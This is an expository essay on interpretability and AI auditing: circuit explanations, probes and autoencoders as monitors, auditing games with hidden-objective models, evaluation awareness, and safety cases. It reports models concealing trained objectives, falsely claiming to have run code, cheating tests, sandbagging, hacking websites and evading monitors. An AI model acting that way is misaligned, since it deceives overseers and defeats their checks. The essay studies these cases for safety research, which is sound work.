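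The method breaks down as the number of layers grows. ARC set up a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on the method for random networks with eight hidden layers. One contestant, jamesrahenry, reported in *predicting a network without running* that well-designed sampling was still the best approach in the contest's first phase.

Random networks also lack the structure that training creates, which is the main difficulty. Winer says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use such structure in an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". It might be impossible to recover this structure from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could in principle be true of a network.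 ARC therefore hopes to record structure as it appears during training.

A further setback came on 4 December 2026, with a counterexample to ARC's conjecture that some mechanistic method always does strictly better than sampling, by a small margin. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found the counterexample after ARC researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on the problem. If the conjecture had been true, AI systems could have searched for methods that beat sampling, and ARC would have had a formal substitute for its informal idea of "mechanistic". The counterexample does not refute the weaker conjecture that a mechanistic method can always at least match sampling, which ARC still believes.

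A mechanistic estimate might not meet the compact-explanation standard, because it explains one number, such as a network's accuracy, and a person might not be able to follow the calculation. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The strict accounting still helps in judging compact explanations, because it shows how much a plausible description of some neurons can leave unexplained.

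### Training networks to have simple circuits

Networks may be hard to explain because training gives them tangled connections, so researchers can try to train networks with fewer connections. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest networks. Each neuron then had just a few connections.

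They trained these networks on computer code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. One was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when they fixed everything else at its average value. The circuit for quotation marks is easy to follow:

1. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark.
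2. Another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
3. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predict text equally well. This is a fairer comparison than the one with the 2022 circuit, because the tasks and the search were the same for both kinds of network.

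So far, these circuits are in new networks, not in the ones people use. The new networks could not simply replace existing ones, because the group estimates that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same ability. The group also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing the simplicity.

Gao replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that extending the method to existing models is probably feasible. One idea is to train "bridges" that translate between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a sparse one, at least for a narrow range of inputs. The group's results with bridges were encouraging but preliminary. Even a good bridge would leave some doubt about whether the two models work the same way, since two networks can give the same answers by different methods, as the two kinds of modular addition show. Researchers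 would have to check that changing the sparse model's circuit has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the ordinary model.

The sparse networks don't have a compact explanation as a whole, either. Gao acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his group isolated. He also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker tests to measure progress. He sees this as room for improvement, and hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model and the first in that series.

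### Whether large models have a compact explanation

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that nobody can yet use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve randomly generated mathematics problems. He can measure the rate by running the model.

That could mean that a compact explanation exists but is hard to find, or that there isn't one. Arithmetic is a good test because the rules people use for it are so short. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin, Anja Reusch and colleagues looked for the neurons that several language models use to do sums. They found many neurons that each respond to some pattern in the numbers and make the answers that fit it more likely, rather than anything like the method children learn at school. For 226 − 68, one neuron might boost every answer between 150 and 180, and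 another every answer that ends in 8. Each neuron is imprecise, but together they can make 158 the most likely answer.

Nikankin and colleagues found that a "bag of heuristics" explains most of language models' accuracy at arithmetic. "The model subtracts the second number from the first" would compactly describe most of a model's answers to subtraction problems, but it would be wrong about the steps and would not predict the mistakes. An explanation that got both right might have to list the heuristics. If other abilities work the same way, an accurate explanation of a whole model would be enormous.

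The heuristics may have more order behind them than this suggests. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025) examined three language models of similar size and found that they represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on several dials. One dial completes a turn every 10 units and so tracks the last digit. The evidence suggests that the models add by combining positions on these dials, much as the modular addition network does. Both findings could be true, because neurons that look like separate heuristics could all be responding to the same helix. One description of the helix could then replace part of the list of heuristics.

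*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model estimates the sum on one path and works out the last digit on another, then combines them to get 95. The second path relies on features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Though this feature looks like a heuristic, it was also active when the model had to work out the year in which a journal volume appeared, a task that does not mention addition. An explanation has to describe such a feature only once, however many tasks use it.

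The same study found that the model reuses features across languages. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features to represent smallness and the idea of an opposite, and other features to put the answer in the right language. The proportion of features common to several languages was more than twice as high as in a smaller model. This gives some reason to hope that larger models reuse more of their parts, and that explanations of them might grow more slowly than the models do.

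These results cover small samples of what the models do, which researchers chose partly because they were likely to be understandable. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each diagram explains the model's response to one prompt, and nobody has combined the diagrams into a short account of the whole model.

Christiano is confident that every regularity in what a computer program does has a good explanation. He points out that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every computational result that surprised them. But he thinks there is a below 50% chance that anyone can find such explanations for neural networks with reasonable effort. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

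His argument from history is better evidence that explanations exist than that they are short. Mathematicians classified the finite simple groups, for example, but the proof took about 15,000 pages.

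## Monitoring and auditing a model

Developers release models long before anyone has a compact explanation of them, so they use whatever tools they have to look for problems. Monitoring means checking a model's actions one at a time while it works. Auditing means examining the model itself, usually before release, for problems that nobody has identified yet. A tool can be good for one of these tasks and nearly useless for the other.

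### Watching one action at a time

An overseer monitoring a model has narrow questions. When a coding agent reports that its tests passed, the overseer needs to know whether the agent ran them. The answer doesn't have to hold for any other conversation. Monitoring therefore calls for the question-answering standard, with a short list of questions in *Q* and a very small budget *B* for each answer.

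A monitor has to be very accurate because bad actions are rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safeguards or started helper agents without permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses would raise at least about 100 false alarms for every real case.

Natural language autoencoders take too much compute for this job. They use about 500 tokens per activation, so they can't practically cover a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens, and many transcripts from real use are longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rule out running one on every token while a large model trains.

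A linear probe takes far less computation than a description written by a language model, because the probe only computes a weighted sum. For an activation of 5,000 numbers, that takes 5,000 multiplications. A language model with 27 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight to write a token, so a 500-token description takes about 13.5 trillion multiplications, or 2.7 billion times as many.

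Probes can be more accurate as well. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that a probe scored 0.77 on the sycophancy test where Jakkli and colleagues' oracle had an AUROC of 0.60. The probe had an unfair advantage, because the researchers scored it on its training examples. Bauer and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found that even oracles trained for a particular task failed to beat probes.

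A probe detects only the property that someone chose in advance and collected examples of. This is often acceptable to overseers, since they usually know which actions they want to catch. A probe also outputs a score without an explanation, which matters when the score triggers an alarm and someone has to work out what happened.

A slower tool can help at that point. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code-running tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It may have been covering something up or may simply have ignored the tool.

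The verbaliser's descriptions supported the second explanation. They indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that number. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The researchers checked this account with a different method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the sum, and it contributed more to the answer than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The researchers could explain this one misleading answer without knowing how the model does arithmetic in general.

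### The auditing game

An auditor has no list of actions to watch for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues turned this problem into a game. They gave a model a secret objective and asked teams who did not know about it to find out what was wrong.

The secret involved reward models, which are programs that score a language model's responses during training as a stand-in for human judgement. A reward model can have biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do this in two stages:

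1. They trained it on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained it to act on 47 of these biases when it talked to users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

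Three of the four teams found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed. It could only converse with the model and had no access to the weights or training data. Because only one team worked under these limits, the game could not show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

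A tool that answered questions perfectly would have been of limited use to these teams at first. They could have asked whether the model adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, but they would have thought to ask only if they already suspected it, and there were 46 more habits to think of. A team that learned that the model did whatever it believed reward models favour could have explained all 47 habits in one sentence. The team could also have predicted that the model might act on the other five biases, which nobody had trained it to do. To win the game, a team therefore needed a compact explanation, though only of one aspect of the model.

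### An AI agent as the auditor

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. The agent could talk to the model, and in different runs it also had a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of these. It won if its report showed that the model knew that its habits were documented biases of reward models.

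Anthropic gives the success rates for agents without training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the other combinations compared:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the interpretability tools |
|---|---|
| None | 12–15% success with a natural language autoencoder, under 3% without one |
| Everything | The natural language autoencoder raised the success rate; the sparse autoencoder did not |
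| Only the first stage, which included the invented documents | Search did well by itself; the natural language autoencoder added nothing |

In a typical win without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations. Some described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models, and a few mentioned the Oxford study. The sparse autoencoder had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. In an earlier automated version of the game, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when its training included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as a way to search them.

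The success without training data matters because a real flaw may not come from any identifiable set of documents. But a success rate of 12 to 15% is low. If each run had an independent 12% chance, ten runs would have a 72% chance of at least one success, but they would also produce about nine wrong reports, and someone would still have to work out which report was right.

The researchers also had knowledge that an ordinary auditor would lack. They took activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When natural language autoencoders were trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through, their explanations didn't mention reward models, although they often mentioned individual habits. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights held information from the invented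 documents even though its training as a verbaliser did not include them. A developer auditing a model would probably make the same choice, but it means the tool may have drawn on information in its own weights as well as in the activations.

Agents with the least data to search did better than agents with all of it, because the agents assumed that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training. When they had data from those stages, they spent most of their time searching it. When they didn't, they often searched the remaining data for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The agents with all the data also had these documents, but the later-stage data led them to ask the wrong questions.

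Natural language autoencoders helped agents see what a model's habits had in common, but did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. This is some evidence that they are useful for explaining a model, though they would have given little help to an auditor who wanted a complete list of its faults.

### The reply in Russian

The Russian reply from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 came up in a real audit, not a game. The word "vodka" in the user's message seems not to have caused it, because descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

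The team then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply well before it began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

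Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seem too doubtful that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question. The model had already replied in Russian, so it would have been natural to ask what language it thought the user spoke. An investigator could ask the oracle this for every token of the message, or start with a standard list of questions about what the model believes about its user. The argument is more convincing for a fault that has not yet caused strange behaviour, because the investigator then has no clue to start from.

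They also argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. If someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without getting anything from the activation. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on this ratio:

probability of the report if the claim is true / probability of the report if the claim is false

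Suppose an oracle answers "yes" 90% of the time when the model represents the user as Russian, and 30% of the time when it doesn't. A "yes" then triples the odds that the model represents the user as Russian. Suppose a verbaliser mentions Russian in half of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. A mention then multiplies the odds by 50, even though the verbaliser misses five times as many true cases as the oracle. These numbers are invented, but the verbaliser hardly mentioned other languages in the five conversations, which suggests that false mentions were rare.

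This argument has two limits. First, a person who reads hundreds of descriptions after seeing a Russian reply will notice every mention of Russia and may overlook equally frequent mentions of something else. Counting the languages across five conversations guards against this, because the reply fixed which language to look for. Second, a missing mention proves little. In the example, a verbaliser that didn't mention Russian would only halve the odds, while a "no" from the oracle would divide them by 7. A direct question can therefore be better for ruling out a suspicion, although unprompted descriptions are better for forming one.

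The training data confirmed the explanation. It is one sentence long and covers all five languages, and the developers learned from it what to repair. People had worked out this compact explanation of the fault from the tool's answers about single tokens.

### Whether a model suspects a test

Auditors have a further problem if a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations contained the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

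To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and had another model read the descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 showed awareness of a test. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for programming. It flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests.

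They treated 4% as an approximate floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Anthropic puts the rate for ordinary conversations with users at under 1%.

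The floor is very uncertain because it rests on two cases out of 50. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% means little by itself. Counting a transcript as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test also magnifies small errors. If descriptions falsely mentioned a test once in 1,000 times, and these errors were independent, about 4.9% of transcripts would count as aware. It is much harder to attribute figures like 26% to either problem.

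Nobody can check what the model believes, so the team tested whether the measurement moved in the right direction. It rose when they added a pattern of activations associated with tests and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measurement fell or stayed the same, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

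These results support comparisons between evaluations, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The method can also miss clear cases. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. The method sampled only 50 tokens from replies that ran to thousands, and even descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention the suspicion.

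Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would take fewer resources. But the question might lead it to put together clues it had not considered at the time, and a deceptive model could lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes might avoid both problems and also take fewer resources.

### What developers report before release

By autumn 2026, natural language autoencoders had become part of Anthropic's routine pre-release checks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, another Claude model used one to investigate transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, looking for places where Mythos 5.1's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

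The findings included cases in which the model:

- left out a caveat that it considered important;
- seemed to have decided on a harmful action before it wrote out its reasoning about whether to take it;
- treated the user as having approved a step that the user never requested;
- believed it was in a fake environment that tested whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and said that the second version won decisively in its runs. The transcript alone shows that this was false, because the model had no way to run code in that session. The descriptions also included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which indicates that the model knew the claim was false. That makes the claim closer to a lie than a mistake, and developers might correct the two differently.

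Anthropic concluded that none of these findings indicated a significant problem with the model's aims, but the evidence for that is limited. The activations came from an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, so the exercise could not show how common each behaviour was or reveal faults that left no outward sign.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, quantifies the model's awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

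cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is a serious gap, because a model that suspects a test and behaves exactly as it otherwise would is much less worrying than one that behaves well only in tests. The judge's score relies on reading a connection between a thought and a choice, and such connections can be wrong. An intervention would be a better test, like the one that showed how much more often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved once Anthropic had subtracted a pattern of activations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

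### Whether auditors need a fuller account

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao bases his case for a more complete understanding on a comparison with a debugger, which can show a programmer several wrong assumptions at once, while printed values reveal only a little at a time. He argues that this matters most when a model's outward behaviour can't show which explanation is right, as when the model might be scheming.

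He also compares some safety methods to changing a program's settings until it works again. A developer who understands the fault is more likely to foresee when a fix will stop working than one who doesn't know why it worked.

The comparison to a debugger supports the question-answering standard more than Gao may intend. A debugger shows a program's state at any moment the programmer chooses, but she has to work out a short explanation of the program herself. Its advantage over printouts is that it shows her things she did not ask about. Natural language autoencoders share some of this advantage, although they can invent details and a debugger doesn't. The programmer can also read the source code to learn what each value is for, while a model's auditor has no readable source code. A commenter on Gao's essay similarly objected that a plan for better debugging would look quite different from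 a plan for full understanding.

The evidence against needing a fuller account comes from auditors who do well without looking inside the model at all. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One kind of model secretly favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, for example, and another invented citations about AI safety. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted up to ten guesses. The table shows how often one of them was right:

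| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. In the first, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In the second, it writes what a user might say. In the third, it continues from an opening that someone else wrote, such as the start of a confession. A helper model writes many varied prompts for each tool. Without the helper, the same tools were no better than ordinary conversation.

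Activation oracles were among the best tools that use a model's internals, but simpler methods often matched them. One kind of model criticised proposals to regulate AI. On one version of it, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either of two helper-model tools. Another kind gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the agent find this. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent could tell what to test. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

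So an auditor can get the right question from a model's output as well as from its activations. But a clue doesn't always lead the auditor to the right question. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed entries about the format of competitive programming problems, and the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

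These results weaken the case for internal tools but don't refute it. Nearly all the advantage of the helper-model tools came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and then had the stricter training against confession, were much harder to audit. No tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points for those models. In a separate game with models that deliberately underperformed, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify them.

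It might be harder for a scheming model to disguise its activations than its answers, which would be a reason to prefer internal tools for the most dangerous cases. *AuditBench* does not support this, since the internal tools did worse on average than plain conversation on models with the stricter training. But that training only taught the models not to confess, and none of them was trying to defeat an audit.

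Auditing therefore needs parts of both standards. Question-answering tools are useful for testing a suspicion, and tools that provide information without being asked a specific question can help an auditor form one. The audit should then produce a compact explanation of the fault, like the one about mistranslated training data, because developers need to know what to fix and where else the fault might appear. None of the successful audits required a compact explanation of the whole model. Such an explanation would be most valuable when an audit finds nothing, since the agent missed the flaw more than three-quarters of the time on the hardest models in *AuditBench*.

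## Arguments that a model is safe

When an audit finds nothing, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model and justify that decision to outsiders. Other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies.

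A safety case has a claim, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an argument as the bridge from what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating. Arguments are easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published outline for offering only evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Ten thousand harmless conversations, for example, are evidence, but a safety case also needs an argument that they are a good guide to the next one.

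### Why the claim is usually universal

For minor harms, the claim can be about a rate. A shop might accept a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours once in 1,000 conversations, but nobody would accept that rate for help with a biological weapon. When a single failure could be catastrophic, the claim has to be universal, or so close to it that the difference hardly matters:

> For every input *x* within the stated use, the model does not do the harmful thing on *x*.

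A developer can make a safety argument easier to defend by narrowing the model's stated use, for instance by filtering requests or cutting off its internet access. The developer can also argue that the model is unable to do the harm. If a model can't design a pathogen even with expert help, no prompt will make it do so, and nobody has to examine prompts one at a time. But this argument fails once a model becomes capable enough, and the developer then has to argue about what the model will do.

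### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that allows up to about 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show this. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take about 300 million clean trials, and one failure a year would take about 110 billion.

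Even these figures assume that the trials are random draws from real use. People who want a model to misbehave don't choose their prompts at random, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. If it misbehaves only when it detects strong evidence that it isn't being tested, no number of ordinary trials will reveal the problem. Developers therefore need evidence about how the model behaves on inputs they haven't tried, and interpretability might provide it.

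### The argument from answers

A developer with a good question-answering tool could argue as follows:

1. The questions cover every way the model could do the harm.
2. The tool's answers are correct.
3. The answers hold for inputs that nobody has tested.
4. Nothing has compromised the tool, and the model cannot deceive it.
5. Therefore, the model does not do the harm within the stated use.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 argues in roughly this way, though mostly from the models' behaviour and only partly from their internals. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains the report's reasoning. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying its own weights out of the company. For each one, Anthropic argues that it is unlikely or that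 the company would stop it in time.

The argument that Anthropic's list of eight dangers is broad enough is that the company tried hard to think of others. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that dealing with the listed dangers is little evidence that unlisted ones are dealt with, because the company designed its defences with the list in mind. The threat model also concentrates on intentional harm. In the events at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, thezvi points out, much of the damage was incidental to what the models were trying to do. An auditor who asked only about malicious plans could have received correct answers and missed the risk of that damage.

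The answers don't all have to be correct if a model would give itself away repeatedly. Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause serious harm, that many of them would happen where the company is watching, and that it would notice at least one. If a monitor catches each attempt with a probability of 10%, it catches at least one of 30 with a probability of

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

This calculation holds only if the monitor's misses are independent. If the model uses one method that reliably avoids detection, the monitor may miss all 30 attempts. Even if the misses are independent, a model that needs only one attempt goes undetected 90% of the time.

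Extending the answers to untested inputs is harder. Anthropic is less confident that it would have found context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances, than pervasive misalignment, which would appear across many kinds of input. thezvi adds that the context could simply be any situation the model confidently classifies as not a test. A tool that correctly answered questions about all possible inputs would remove this difficulty, but such questions can be intractable even for small networks, and a plain-language "no" from the tool would not be a proof.

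Most of Anthropic's argument depends on the models being unable to deceive the people and tools examining them. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence is that models did badly when tested on reasoning without writing it down and on hiding their actions. A model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on purpose, although thezvi thinks descriptions from natural language autoencoders provide some reassurance.

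thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. By his account, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

### How developers have used evidence from inside models

Anthropic's covert-capabilities claim is an inability argument. The company was already using one in February 2026, in its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and listed its general claims. One is that an assessment, which included interpretability investigations, found no evidence of dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. Another is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The first claim means little without the second, because an assessment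 could miss goals that the model was able to hide.

In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". It raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment to low after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The new rating reflected greater uncertainty about the models. Raising the rating was sensible because the argument for safety depends heavily on not having seen problems.

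Arguments that a model is safe have only recently begun to use evidence from inside the model. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* notes that the company's 2025 pilot report used none. It also observes that people who sketch safety cases favor strict logic, while the real evidence is fuzzy and has to be weighed. The commentator was unsure whether weighing evidence so imprecisely could ever give much confidence in a model that might be trying to manipulate the result.

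Internal evidence is most convincing when it shows that something is present. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for its users, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. A few well-supported cases are enough to establish that this happens, but failing to find a dangerous goal, however many times, doesn't establish that a model never has one.

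### The argument from a compact explanation

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers rely too much on tests at the end of development. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design process, and firing birds into the engines is only one step in the argument that they are safe. A developer who says a model is safe because nobody has found a problem leaves out most of what a safety case should contain.

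The engineers' decisions are useful in an argument partly because the engineers know how the engine works. For a neural network, someone would have to discover this after training. With a compact explanation, a developer could argue:

1. The explanation matches what the model computes.
2. Whatever the explanation leaves out can change the result by no more than a stated amount.
3. Given these two facts, the model cannot do the harmful thing on any input within the stated use.
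4. People can check each step.
5. Therefore, the model is safe for that use.

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever a certain score is above zero. Researchers can explain most of the score, and they prove that the explained part is at least 3 for every request for help with a weapon. If they know that the unexplained part is never below −2, the total is always at least 1 and the model always refuses these requests. If they know only that the unexplained part is never below −5, they can't rule out a total as low as −2, so they haven't proved that the model always refuses. They could measure the unexplained part on a million requests and find that it always stays between −0.5 and 0.5, but this is another test result, and it still allows exceptions in up to about 3 in a million requests.

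The explanation also has to be about the right property. People can define "outputs the largest number" exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of deception in terms of weights and activations. The August Risk Report defines a misaligned computation partly by what a reasonable person with full understanding would consider unethical or clearly objectionable. It suggests that this person might need "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". That definition is reasonable for discussing risk, but a proof that a model is safe would need an exact one.

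People could leave the checking to a program whose method they understand, but they would still have to judge whether the property it checks is the one they care about.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this argument on a task simple enough to check completely. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

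The researchers worked out how one model finds the largest number in a list, then confirmed the explanation on all 151 models. Each model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to most. Given 10, 20, 50 and 53, it attends about 41 times as much to 53 as to 50.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that reads a model's weights and calculates an accuracy that the model is certain to reach. The number of arithmetic operations is a measure of the proof's length. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

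| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full explanation, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

A shorter proof requires more understanding, because someone has to show why checking some inputs is enough to know the model is right on the others. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on an input that mixes them. The second proof uses this result to cover all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs without running the model on every one.

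The researchers measured understanding by counting how many numbers someone would still have to fill in by observation to describe the model's behaviour. Running the model on every input leaves about a billion such numbers, while the shorter proofs leave roughly 4,000 to 16,000. The guarantee from one short proof barely changed when the researchers replaced part of the model with an average, which showed that this part hardly depends on the last number in the input. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for models that the explanation fitted more closely.

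The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it does not explain. Suppose 10,000 small errors each push a score up or down by 0.01. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1. But without a proof that they cancel, the guarantee has to allow for a total of 100.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified several parts of the model separately. The errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, the premise that limits the unexplained part may fail even when the explanation is very good.

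A safety case would require much more than a proof that a model is at least 95.3% accurate. That guarantee allows the model to be wrong on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although it is actually wrong on only about 13,000. The proof also doesn't identify which inputs the model gets wrong, so it could not rule out a catastrophe triggered by one of them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for grading explanations that researchers found by other means, since more accurate explanations allow tighter guarantees and simpler ones allow shorter proofs. The later studies of modular addition and of networks that combine permutations also derived bounds from explanations. Those networks were small too, and nobody appears to have produced a useful compact proof for a practical language model.

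### Estimating rare failures without a human explanation

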